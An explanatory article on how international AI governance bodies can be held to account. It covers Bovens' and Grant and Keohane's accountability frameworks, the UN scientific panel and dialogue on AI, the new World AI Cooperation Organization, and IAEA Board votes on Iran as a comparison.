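# Accountability of international AI bodies: who can check, discipline or dissolve them

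## What it means to hold an international body to account

The accountability of international AI bodies concerns who can question, discipline or dissolve the organizations that oversee artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. Governments, researchers and companies have proposed many such organizations. Some would only summarize research, while others could order a developer to stop training a model. A few already exist, including the United Nations' scientific panel on AI and the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. No world electorate can vote their leaders out, and national courts seldom have authority over international organizations. Checks therefore have to come from member governments, auditors, review panels, outside groups or the terms of the founding instrument. That instrument is the treaty, resolution or bylaws that create a body and fix its powers.

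### Defining accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, which has a duty to explain and justify what it has done, and an account-holder (Bovens mostly writes "forum"), which may ask questions and reach a judgement. Depending on that judgement, the actor may face consequences. This meaning is narrower than the common use of "accountability" as a loose synonym for good conduct, and it lets an observer establish whether accountability is present.

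The exchange has three stages. The actor first supplies information about its conduct and, after a failure, its reasons. The account-holder then questions the account, and finally approves or condemns it. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, even if nobody ever imposes them, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanction" because ombudsmen, the officials who investigate complaints against public bodies, often cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. The consequences don't have to come from the account-holder. An audit office may expose waste and leave it to parliament to press the minister, who presses the agency. Consequences can also be informal. When Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, had to answer allegations of nepotism and corruption in court, the bad publicity itself damaged her reputation and career.

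Several related ideas overlap with accountability but are distinct from it. Transparency gives an account-holder the information it needs, but an agency could publish every internal document and still face nobody with the authority to question it. Control includes orders given in advance, so a ministry can control an agency by telling it what to do next year, without asking it to explain anything. Legal responsibility concerns only whether an actor obeyed the law. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, by the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane (2005), gives the example of Nike, which campaigners in the late 1990s held to account for its contractors' sweatshops although the company had not necessarily broken any law. Legitimacy is the general acceptance that a body has a right to its power. Accountability can strengthen legitimacy, but a campaigning charity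 may have wide public trust while answering to almost nobody except its donors and members. Independence is freedom from instruction, and it is compatible with accountability, since a judge takes no orders on how to decide a case but must still answer for taking a bribe.

The line between accountability and control is less settled than this list suggests. Grant and Keohane hold that accountability always operates after the fact. They class a US president's veto as a check, because it prevents an action, and impeachment as accountability, because it punishes one. Bovens, however, counts a veto among the consequences that an account-holder may impose. These views are closer than they look. If a governing board (the smaller organ that directs a body between meetings of its full membership) hears the executive head defend a decision and then blocks it, the board has judged an account. A rule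 that merely requires two signatures before anything happens is a useful constraint, but it doesn't require anyone to justify anything.

### Who is entitled to an account

Bovens's definition leaves open who the account-holder should be. Grant and Keohane describe two rival answers. In the delegation model, power-holders should answer to those who entrusted them with power. In the participation model, they should answer to the people whose interests their decisions affect, whether or not those people have a vote.

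This helps explain why arguments about the World Bank, which lends to governments for development, so often go unresolved. Bank officials point out that they answer to their superiors and ultimately to the states that set up the Bank. Campaigners reply that the Bank does not answer to the poor people who live with its projects. Each side is right by its own standard. In a national democracy, elections largely hide this tension because the same voters grant power and live under it, but no election does this for an international body.

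Both models have serious weaknesses at the international level. Delegation favours those who delegate power. At the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), voting weights let the major financial powers control the executive boards, and ordinary people in member countries have little say. Participation requires a way to decide who counts as affected. Grant and Keohane observe that if a stake in the outcome were enough, every buyer of petrol could claim a place in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' organization. A body that governs AI might affect nearly everyone. Grant and Keohane consider proposals for global participatory institutions premature and prefer workable substitutes, such as a right to comment for those subject to a particular rule.

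Delegation can also create either an agent or a trustee. A principal expects an agent to do what the principal would have done, and treats any departure as a failure. A trustee has discretion, and can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within the powers of the office and served the office's purpose. The difference matters a lot for a technical body, because governments that wanted an obedient agent will see an unwelcome scientific finding as misconduct, while those that appointed a trustee will not, provided the experts did their job properly.

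Grant and Keohane identify seven accountability mechanisms that already operate in world politics. The first four in the table below rest mainly on delegation. The other three involve some form of participation by different groups.

| Mechanism | Account-holder | What the actor may lose | Example from Grant and Keohane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors within an organization | Career prospects | The UN Secretary-General's authority over staff |
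| Supervisory | States | Freedom to act, or office | Executive boards of the World Bank and IMF |
| Fiscal | Funders | Budget | Governments that withhold UN dues |
| Legal | Courts | Authority or, for individuals, liberty | The International Criminal Court |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Capital or custom | Investors who refuse to lend to a government in a financial crisis |
| Peer | Comparable organizations | Cooperation and support | An independent marine body's check of Greenpeace's claims against Shell |
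| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Prestige | Damage to US influence from acting alone |

Grant and Keohane rank multilateral organizations among the most accountable actors in world politics, because states supervise them closely and pay for much of what they do. That ranking is a judgement, and a comparison they cite gives it little support. In 2003 the One World Trust scored five multilateral organizations, six firms and seven non-governmental organizations (NGOs) on eight criteria, and the three groups scored about the same. But half of the criteria concerned outsiders, such as whether they could complain or obtain information, so strong supervision by states combined with weak rights for everybody else could produce a middling score. Grant and Keohane call sanctions the weak point of global accountability, since only the powerful can impose them. A small, poor member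 state may therefore have a right to an account but no means of enforcing it.

### Answering to several account-holders at once

Most international bodies face more than one of these mechanisms. Jonathan Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, argued that the combination can do harm. He distinguished five meanings of accountability: transparency, liability, controllability, responsibility and responsiveness. These can conflict. For instance, an organization that faithfully carries out its overseers' instructions may have to disregard what its users want. Its leaders may then alternate between following orders and courting "customers", until neither group is satisfied. Koppell called this condition "multiple accountabilities disorder". His case was the early history of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which administers the internet's address directory.

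An international body can also benefit from having many overseers. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* (Schillemans and Bovens, 2011) quotes Keohane's earlier remark that an agent who cannot openly defy the public may find it cleverer to add principals (overseers it answers to), so that accountability erodes in practice. The agent can then turn to whichever principal is most sympathetic.

The reply to both worries is that when several account-holders oversee the same body, some may notice what others miss. This helps if one of them is captured, meaning that it comes to serve the interests of the body it oversees. If each of three overseers had a one-in-five chance of missing an abuse, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it less than once in a hundred times (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). Privately run prisons in Britain once worked roughly on this principle. A government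 controller sat on site and might well have grown too close to the prison's director, but inspectors, auditors, an ombudsman and the courts also watched the prison. The calculation would not hold if the overseers' failures had a shared cause, such as the prison hiding the same file from all of them.

Schillemans and Bovens looked for Koppell's disorder in five Dutch public agencies, including the land registry and the forest authority, each of which answered to both a ministry and a separate board. From interviews and the minutes of board meetings, they found some blame-shifting, some strain on senior managers' time and a risk that the boards would become ornamental. They did not find paralysis, and ministry officials valued the boards as an early warning of trouble. Two other findings give less reason for optimism about international bodies. The boards usually sided with the agency against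 the ministry, which makes them poor insurance against capture. And the ministry prevailed in each conflict between board and ministry that the study describes, whereas an international body with a hundred or more member governments may have no one with the final say.

Later research suggests that contradictory demands matter more than the number of people making them. *Conflictual Accountability* (Schillemans, Overman and colleagues, 2021) draws on 496 complete survey responses from the heads of public agencies in seven countries. Almost all felt answerable to many parties, but only about half thought those parties' expectations conflicted. Where they did, more senior officials tended to represent the ministry in meetings with the agency, although the survey cannot establish cause. In *Dissecting multiple accountabilities* (Aleksovska and Schillemans, 2022), which gave 270 Dutch regulators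 realistic hypothetical cases, conflicting demands had a stronger effect than the number of account-holders on whether the regulators sought help or put off a decision. Both studies covered national officials, and international ones may behave differently, but the findings support agreeing on common standards before adding another overseer.

### Four legal forms

The mechanisms for holding a body to account depend a good deal on how its founders set it up. In a treaty organization, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, a treaty between states sets out the body's purposes, organs and powers. The member states are the main parties that hold it to account, and they can press their views through supervision and funding. But such organizations are usually immune from suit in national courts.

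The UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, can also create a subsidiary body by resolution, without a new treaty, as it did with the UN's scientific panel on AI. It can later change the body's mandate or dissolve the body by passing another resolution. The body is therefore accountable to the Assembly as a whole, and an individual government that dislikes its work needs a majority to change or end it.

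A non-profit corporation exists under the law of a single country. The best-known international example is ICANN, which also has a multi-stakeholder structure in which companies, technical experts, civil society and governments share formal roles, including in how the board is chosen or advised. Mueller (2009), in *ICANN Inc Accountability and Participation in the Governance of Critical Internet Resources*, noted that private corporations answer to their members or shareholders, to customers who can go to a competitor, and to courts or regulators. A non-profit has no shareholders, and if it alone runs a worldwide system, it has no competitors. Unless its bylaws give somebody the rights of a member, courts and regulators have to provide most of the accountability. ICANN had responded to critics mainly by adding opportunities for public comment, review and participation, and Mueller questioned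 whether participation could make up for the missing checks.

Informal networks have even less legal structure. They are standing groups of national officials with no founding treaty and no legal power of their own. Central bankers and securities regulators often coordinate their policies through them. Grant and Keohane rate the constraints on such networks as "quite weak". It is often unclear who delegated power to them, outsiders rarely see their proceedings, and the officials answer mainly to one another. Members may keep each other honest if their interests differ, but they may collude at everyone else's expense if their interests coincide.

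How much a gap in any of these arrangements matters depends on what the body can do. Grant and Keohane argue that NGOs' lack of formal accountability is less dangerous while they are weak and becomes more serious as they gain influence. This applies even more strongly to AI. If a panel that only writes reports makes a mistake, governments can disregard it and other scientists can publish a correction. A body that could halt AI development would impose its mistakes directly. It might stop useful work without good reason, fail to stop something dangerous, or favour one country's developers over another's, and a judgement a year later might repair none of this. That strengthens the case for checks before an order takes effect, as well as penalties afterwards. But heavy scrutiny can also make a body too cautious. Grant and Keohane expected that the World Bank, after years of attacks over its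 large dams, would hesitate to build any more, even where a dam would do good. For the same reason, the leaders of an AI agency could end up never using their power to halt development.

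## The international AI bodies that exist and whom they answer to

None of the international AI bodies that governments have set up can order a developer to do anything. The United Nations has a scientific panel that writes reports and an annual conference at which governments and others discuss AI. China has led the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) to spread AI skills and coordinate standards. National AI safety institutes cooperate only through an informal network. Because the bodies' powers are so limited, gaps in their founding instruments do little harm for now, but those gaps would matter much more if a later agreement gave any of the bodies more power.

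### Origins of the UN bodies

Both UN bodies began as proposals from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that advised the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. According to Leila Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington, the group spent nearly a year looking for gaps in the international discussion of AI and concluded that the discussion needed a scientific basis. It started work in 2023 and finished in 2024 with *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report that recommended a scientific panel and a global dialogue open to all countries. The group advised only the Secretary-General, who was free to disregard it, and it disbanded after delivering its report.

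Governments took up both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and kept military AI outside the remit of both. The experts now answer mainly to the General Assembly, which represents 193 governments.

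### The terms of the Scientific Panel

Paragraph 1 provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in their personal capacity, so they represent neither a government nor an employer. Their main task is to write an annual report synthesizing existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report should be relevant to policy without prescribing any. This makes the members trustees more than agents, in Grant and Keohane's sense.

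The Secretary-General has a large say in who sits on the Panel. Under paragraph 3, he runs an open call and recommends a list of 40 people, whom the Assembly then appoints. The list has one name per seat, so the Assembly can accept or refuse it but does not choose among candidates. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, the first call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 per seat. The resolution limits the Secretary-General's discretion. He must look for outstanding expertise, balance the list by region and gender, take account of candidates from developing countries and give "due consideration" to people whom governments nominate. UN employees are ineligible, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

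That cap limits any one country or company to 5% of the seats. But the country limit counts members by nationality, not by which government nominated them, so a government could still back sympathetic experts from other countries.

Paragraph 2 of the resolution requires candidates to disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep disclosing for as long as they serve. The rule matters because members keep their outside posts. One co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is also a professor in Montreal and co-president of the research organization LawZero. The other, the journalist Maria Ressa, co-founded the news site Rappler. But the resolution does not name anyone to examine the disclosures, state which interests would disqualify a person, or require the disclosures to be published.

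The Panel has to report to governments in person. It updates the Assembly "up to twice a year", in a session where all members can put their views to the co-chairs. This sets a maximum but no minimum, so a year without a session would arguably comply. The Panel also presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue. Neither the Assembly nor the Dialogue approves the report, and the United Nations describes the findings as "not subject to UN review or approval". (Governments do approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC.) The lack of government approval protects the Panel's findings from being softened before publication, but it also leaves quality control largely to the 40 members. They must take part in reviewing the Panel's work and may consult outside experts informally, but the resolution does not require them to send a draft to anyone.

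Governments and donors also have less visible influence through money and staff. Paragraph 10 of the resolution asks the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources", so it brings no new budget. Amandeep Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, and his office coordinate the secretariat, which includes staff from two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. These officials do not direct the scientific work, but they may give "substantive support" if the Panel asks. They have their own superiors in the UN system, so the co-chairs depend on people they do not manage. Paragraph 11 encourages states, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily, and requires that these contributions be public. An AI developer could therefore help pay for a panel that assesses its products. Publication would let critics notice this,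 but the resolution does not limit the size of contributions or make anyone responsible for refusing them.

The resolution also contains no procedure for removing a member or correcting a report. Suppose that in 2027 a newspaper found that a member had concealed a large shareholding in an AI company. The member would have broken the disclosure rule, but the resolution sets no penalty for doing so. Colleagues could press the member to resign. The Assembly could presumably end the appointment by passing a new resolution, but that would be slow and political. Otherwise the member would stay until the term ended in 2029. The Panel could correct an error in a report in the next annual report, but it has no duty to investigate a complaint. By Bovens's test, the Panel supplies information and its co-chairs face questions, but the consequences are weak and mostly distant.

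### The appointment vote and the first Dialogue

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus but was divided over the Panel's members. In February 2026 it approved the 40 appointments by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the tally does not include the other 72 UN members. The United States had requested the recorded vote, and objected to the Panel itself as an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

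The result shows that even a very powerful government can do little through the Assembly on its own, but the United States has other means of pressure. The Panel relies on the UN's general resources, and withholding UN dues is one of the fiscal sanctions that Grant and Keohane list. The Panel also works from existing research and has no power to demand information from companies. Many of the leading developers are American, so a hostile US government could make it harder for the Panel to learn about them by discouraging them from cooperating.

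Ukraine abstained for a different reason. Its delegates supported the Panel but were concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. This was an early test of the disclosure rule, and it showed that no one had the role of judging disputed cases. Because a single vote covered all 40 appointments, Ukraine could not register its doubt about one expert without withholding support from all of them.

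The members' terms began on 12 February 2026, and they elected Bengio and Ressa on 3 March. The UN had announced the Panel's inaugural annual report for the first Global Dialogue, which took place in Geneva about four months later, in July. The document that the Panel produced that month is titled a preliminary report. The Russian edition of its summary, the United Nations' *Предварительный доклад Независимой международной научной группы по искусственному интеллекту* (2026), says that the aim is a balanced analysis, defined as an assessment of empirical evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. It describes the potential benefits of AI as enormous, provided that people introduce and use it thoughtfully. The definition of balance helps accountability because it gives critics a standard that the Panel set for itself.

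The Dialogue has, by design, little power to hold others to account. It meets once a year for no more than two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and brings companies, researchers and civil society groups together with governments. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and they write a summary. Participants can criticize the Panel's report in public, which may affect its reputation, but they cannot send the report back. Because outsiders can take part, the Dialogue is the closest thing in the resolution to Grant and Keohane's participation model.

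### What happens if the Assembly does not renew the mandate

Paragraph 12 provides that the continuation of the Panel's and the Dialogue's terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" when the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact in its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The paragraph sets no end date for the two bodies, and the word "may" leaves the Assembly free not to take up the question. This is weaker than a sunset clause, which would end both bodies on a set date unless the Assembly renewed them.

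It is less clear what would happen if the Assembly took no decision, but the text gives more support to the reading that the Panel would continue. Paragraph 1 establishes the Panel without a time limit, and paragraph 5 convenes the Dialogue annually with no final year. If governments had meant the Panel to expire in 2027 or 2028, they could easily have written that. The UN also describes the Panel as a "standing" mechanism, in contrast to the time-bound advisory body. A government that wanted the Panel gone could still argue that the word "continuation" implies a mandate that lasts only until the review, so the mandate would end without a new decision.

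The Panel would still need members after the present terms end on 11 February 2029. The resolution does not state whether the present members may serve again, or whether the Secretary-General must issue a second call without new instructions. The first round took about 20 weeks from the opening of the call to the start of the members' terms, so on the same timetable a second call would have to open by late September 2028. If the Secretary-General sent no list, or the Assembly did not approve one, the Panel would keep its legal mandate but have no members. Inaction would therefore probably favour the Panel's supporters at the review but its opponents a year later.

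### The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO is founded on a treaty rather than a resolution, so it answers to the states that join it. Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the organization in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Guterres present. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. By early August it had 37 signatories. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists them by region. Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but no member of the European Union or the G7 group of rich democracies.

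WAICO's agreement takes effect after three ratifications. A state normally signs a treaty first and then ratifies it, which is the formal consent that binds the state, often after a vote in its legislature. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) prints the decision in full. It is a single sentence and contains no reservation, meaning that China did not exempt itself from any provision. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* reported on 10 November that China was the first of the then 38 founding members to approve the agreement. On that count, WAICO still needed two more ratifications before it could operate as a legal body.

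Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, has reviewed the agreement's main provisions. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, providing training, supporting open-source projects, and aligning national strategies, rules and technical standards. Magliveras speculates that it might one day issue legally binding principles. But none of the functions he lists lets it give orders, and voluntary standards look more likely, at least at first.

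The agreement creates only two organs, a Council of member states that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session, but the agreement does not specify the chairperson's powers. There is no separate governing board to supervise the Secretariat between sessions, though the Council may set up subsidiary bodies and could give one that task. Until it does, the staff in Shanghai may work for months without close supervision by the members.

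The Council decides by consensus where it can. If every effort at consensus fails, a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting. Abstentions do not count as votes, so they lower the number needed. At least two-thirds of all members must attend. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision in an organization of 29 members, but the minimum is 14 if nobody abstains. Two-thirds of 29 is 19.3, so the quorum is 20 members, and two-thirds of 20 is 13.3. He also warns that one vote in favour would be enough in an organization of three members. With only the quorum of two present, this is true only if one of them abstains. The table gives the figures for three sizes of membership, assuming that each member has one vote and none abstains.

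| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Abstentions could greatly reduce these numbers. If 26 of 38 members attended and 14 of them abstained, eight votes, about a fifth of the membership, would carry a decision. So a government that dislikes a proposal but doesn't want to offend its sponsor would do better to vote against it than to abstain, and better still to stay away if that would break the quorum.

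The low threshold for entry into force makes the first months especially important. The Council will adopt WAICO's financial regulations, set the scale of members' contributions and, Magliveras presumes, write its own rules of procedure. If it met with only three members, two states could decide all of this. Countries that ratified later would inherit these rules and, if consensus failed, would need a two-thirds majority to change them. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and has already ratified, so it is well placed to shape the rules even with a single vote. Magliveras calls WAICO a project that one state has devised and so far executed. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to genuine pluralism or to the spread of Chinese-led standards, and there is no record of decisions yet from which to judge.

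Funding could also shift the balance among members. Annual contributions will follow the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, and the Council may take a country's level of development into account. WAICO may also earn revenue from cooperative projects and accept contributions from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each outside contribution, and none may distort the organization's purposes. This is stricter in one respect than the UN Panel's rule, which relies on publicity and gives nobody a veto. However, the safeguard depends on the Council's willingness to refuse money, and members that hope to benefit from a donor's projects may be reluctant to do so.

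People and groups outside governments seem to have few ways to question WAICO. According to SESEC, the Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers, but SESEC mentions no similar status for companies or civil society. A company could thus give money to WAICO without being able to observe its work formally, and a campaign group would have to persuade a member government to raise its concerns. Magliveras's commentary does not discuss audit, dispute settlement, immunity or dissolution, so it does not show whether the agreement covers them. Such clauses would matter a good deal to an unpaid contractor or an employee with a grievance.

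A dissatisfied member can leave WAICO if it gives at least one year's written notice and pays any contributions it already owes. The notice period prevents a government from leaving suddenly to escape its dues, but it also keeps a state that objects to a decision in the organization for another year. A threat to leave would carry little weight if it came from a small country that depends on WAICO for training or technology. Losing a large contributor would do the organization far more harm.

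### Guterres's call for a global framework

On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). This is more ambitious than any of these bodies. His deadline falls in the same Assembly session as the review of the Global Digital Compact. Resolution 79/325 already offers one route towards such a framework, since it requires the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance and feed the results into that review.

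The UN Panel could serve as a partial model for oversight, because governments accepted its mandate by consensus and it already works independently of them. Its independence suits a body that only publishes findings. An overseer whose judgements could cost a developer money or stop its work would also need safeguards that the Panel's terms lack, starting with a way to remove a compromised member and a duty to reconsider a finding that someone has shown to be wrong.

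## Control by member governments: boards, votes and budgets at the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, has powers that the new AI bodies lack. It sends inspectors into member states to check that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons, a system known as safeguards, and it can report a government to the UN Security Council. Its members control it through a 35-seat Board of Governors, which runs the Agency, and a General Conference of all members, which meets once a year. The IAEA's Statute, a treaty that opened for signature in 1956, sets out the rules for both.

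### Who sits on the Board

The General Conference elects 22 of the Board's members for two-year terms. Twenty of these seats follow fixed regional quotas, such as five for Latin America and one for the Far East, and the other two are each open to a wider group of regions. A country that holds one of the 20 regional seats cannot run in the same category for the next term.

The outgoing Board chooses the remaining 13 members, who serve for one year and may be chosen again every year. It starts with the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of raw materials such as uranium. The Statute divides the world into eight areas, and the Board adds the most advanced state from each area not represented among the ten. The Board currently fills 13 seats this way, so the ten must come from five of the eight areas.

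Member governments elect most of the Board, so those members answer in some degree to the wider membership. The Board itself designates the rest, based on its judgement of their nuclear technology. Designated members are less accountable to other governments, but they ensure that the Board always includes some governments whose own nuclear scientists can follow a technical argument with the secretariat.

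### Budget and leadership

Each Board member has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting, but decisions on the amount of the budget need a two-thirds majority. A quorum is 24 members.

The Director General, who heads the secretariat, drafts the budget, and the Board submits it to the General Conference. The Conference can approve the draft or send it back with recommendations, but it cannot write its own. The Board needs a two-thirds majority to set the budget figure, and the Conference needs the same majority on financial questions. If every Board member votes, 24 must support the figure and 12 can block it, so a minority has more power over the budget than over almost any other decision.

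The Board also appoints the Director General, with the Conference's approval, for a four-year term. The Statute places the Director General "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board, but it contains no procedure for removing one mid-term. The Director General and staff may not take instructions from outside the Agency, and every member promises not to try to influence them. The Board can therefore direct the Director General by a vote, but individual governments may not.

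### From an inspector's finding to the Security Council

Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it must call on the state to correct it and must report the matter to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state still fails to act within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the Agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials. The General Conference may also suspend a persistent violator on the Board's recommendation.

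This procedure checks the secretariat as well as the state under inspection. A mistaken or biased inspector cannot bring sanctions on a country, because a majority of the Board members that vote must first accept the finding, and the Security Council must then agree on a response. But governments may accept or reject a technical finding for political reasons. The Statute also sets no deadline for the Board's report, and in Iran's case almost 15 months passed between the finding and the report.

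### The June 2025 vote on Iran

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. UN Geneva (2025) reported 19 votes for, three against and 11 abstentions, which leaves two of the 35 members uncounted. According to MyJoyOnline, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The resolution cited Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material at several undeclared locations.

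The resolution's 19 votes in favour were enough on any reading of the rules, because they were a majority of the entire 35-member Board. If every abstaining or absent member had voted no, the sponsors (the United States, Britain, France and Germany) would still have won by 19 to 16. The Statute does not define "present and voting". If the phrase excludes abstentions, as it does at WAICO, only 22 votes counted, and 12 would have been a majority. On that reading, with three governments opposed, four votes in favour would have carried the resolution if all the other members had abstained.

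A finding passed by four votes to three would have had the same legal force, but Iran could easily have dismissed it as the view of a few rivals.

### What the Board and Iran have done since

Iran responded at once by announcing that it would build a new uranium enrichment plant "in a secure location", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June. Iran International reported that after the ceasefire, Iran's parliament voted 221 to none, with one abstention, to suspend cooperation with the Agency.

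The Board has since adopted three more resolutions, in November 2025 (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*), June 2026 (Oman Observer, *IAEA board passes resolution*) and September 2026 (Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). The September vote finally sent the matter to the Security Council.

| Date of vote | What the Board decided | For | Against | Abstaining | Iran's position afterwards |
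|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Iran is in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Announced a new enrichment plant |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran must comply fully and give information on its uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 | Cancelled an agreement on resuming safeguards at the bombed sites |
| 10 June 2026 | Iran must declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it | 21 | 3 | 10 | Still refused access |
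| 9 September 2026 | The Director General must report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Offered inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic deal |

Board terms run from one General Conference to a later one, so the last three votes took place within a single Board year. Across them, support rose from 19 to 23 and abstentions fell from 12 to eight, while votes against stayed at three (Russia, China and Niger). Some governments that had abstained evidently lost patience. Venezuela could not take part in the June 2026 vote, for reasons the Oman Observer does not give.

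The larger majorities have not brought the inspectors back. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported from the Board's November meeting that in the previous quarter the Agency had inspected only the Bushehr power plant, which the strikes had not damaged. The Agency estimates that before the war Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The Agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but inspectors have been unable to verify it since June 2025.

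The Board's votes are only partly to blame for this. Iran cancelled the agreement on resuming safeguards in direct response to the November 2025 resolution, but its refusal to open the bombed sites followed an attack by two states. In early November 2026, Iran told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the US president was threatening more strikes, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

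The Security Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any measure. When the Board last reported Iran, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and then passed a series of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Statute's procedure was the same both times, but the Council's permanent members were no longer willing to act together.

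### Iran's complaints against the Agency

Iran also accuses the Agency of misconduct. On 20 June 2025 Iran wrote to the Security Council about statements by the Director General, Rafael Grossi. The letter became an official Council document, according to the UN library's record of the United Nations' *Letter dated 20 June 2025* (2025). Iran International reported that Iran called Grossi's conduct "politicized and selective" and a violation of the Statute. In November 2026 Iran's mission in Vienna again accused him of a double standard over attacks on nuclear facilities, according to *Iran’s Vienna mission slams Grossi’s ‘selective outrage’ over attacks on nuclear facilities* (2026) in the Iranian state outlet Press TV.

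Another complaint concerns confidentiality. After the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, Iran wrote to the Agency to insist that it keep what it knows confidential. The Statute already forbids staff to disclose confidential information. An AI agency with access to developers' model weights or unpublished methods would raise the same worry, since a rival company or government might pay a great deal for them.

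Whatever their merits, Iran has no neutral place within the Agency to take these complaints. The Board supervises Grossi, but one of its most influential members bombed Iran. The Board's resolution finding Iran in non-compliance also opened by commending the secretariat's "professional, independent and impartial efforts" (IAEA, 2025). Under the Statute, unresolved disputes about its meaning go to the International Court of Justice, but only states can be parties to cases there, so Iran could perhaps sue another member but not the Agency. If the UN General Assembly authorizes it, the Board or the General Conference may ask the Court for an advisory opinion, but Iran would need a majority in one of those two bodies to have its question put.

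### Who can block a decision, and who can lose

Iran also objected that the September 2026 resolution passed by a vote instead of by consensus, which requires that no member object. Under a consensus rule, Russia or China alone could have blocked all four resolutions, so the voting rule determines which governments have to be persuaded.

Three kinds of voting rule are common in international bodies. The IAEA gives each state one vote. The World Bank and the IMF weight votes largely by members' financial stakes. Other bodies require consensus or, like WAICO, seek it before voting.

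The table shows how much the results differ for a hypothetical board of 35 states, assuming they all vote. Under weighted voting, one state would have 30% of the votes, four would have 10% each and the other 30 would have 1% each.

| Rule | Fewest states that can block | Most states that can lose |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote; simple majority | 18 | 17 |
| One state, one vote; two-thirds majority | 12 | 11 |
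| Weighted votes; simple majority | 3 | 31 |
| Weighted votes; 75% majority | 1 | 25 |
| Consensus | 1 | 0 |

Under weighted voting with a simple majority, the largest state, two mid-sized states and one small state together hold 51% of the votes and can overrule the other 31 members. Raising the threshold to 75% protects more of the small states but lets the largest block decisions alone. Consensus formally protects every member equally, but a small country that depends on a larger one for money or security may not dare to object.

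A high voting threshold restrains the secretariat when staff need members' approval to act, but protects it when members want to stop something staff are already allowed to do. A two-thirds rule for approving the budget therefore limits an ambitious secretariat, while the same rule for correcting its mistakes would shield it. This distinction would be vital for an agency able to halt AI training. A high threshold for ordering each halt would guard against rash decisions, and a low threshold for lifting one would help members end a halt that the agency was wrong to maintain.

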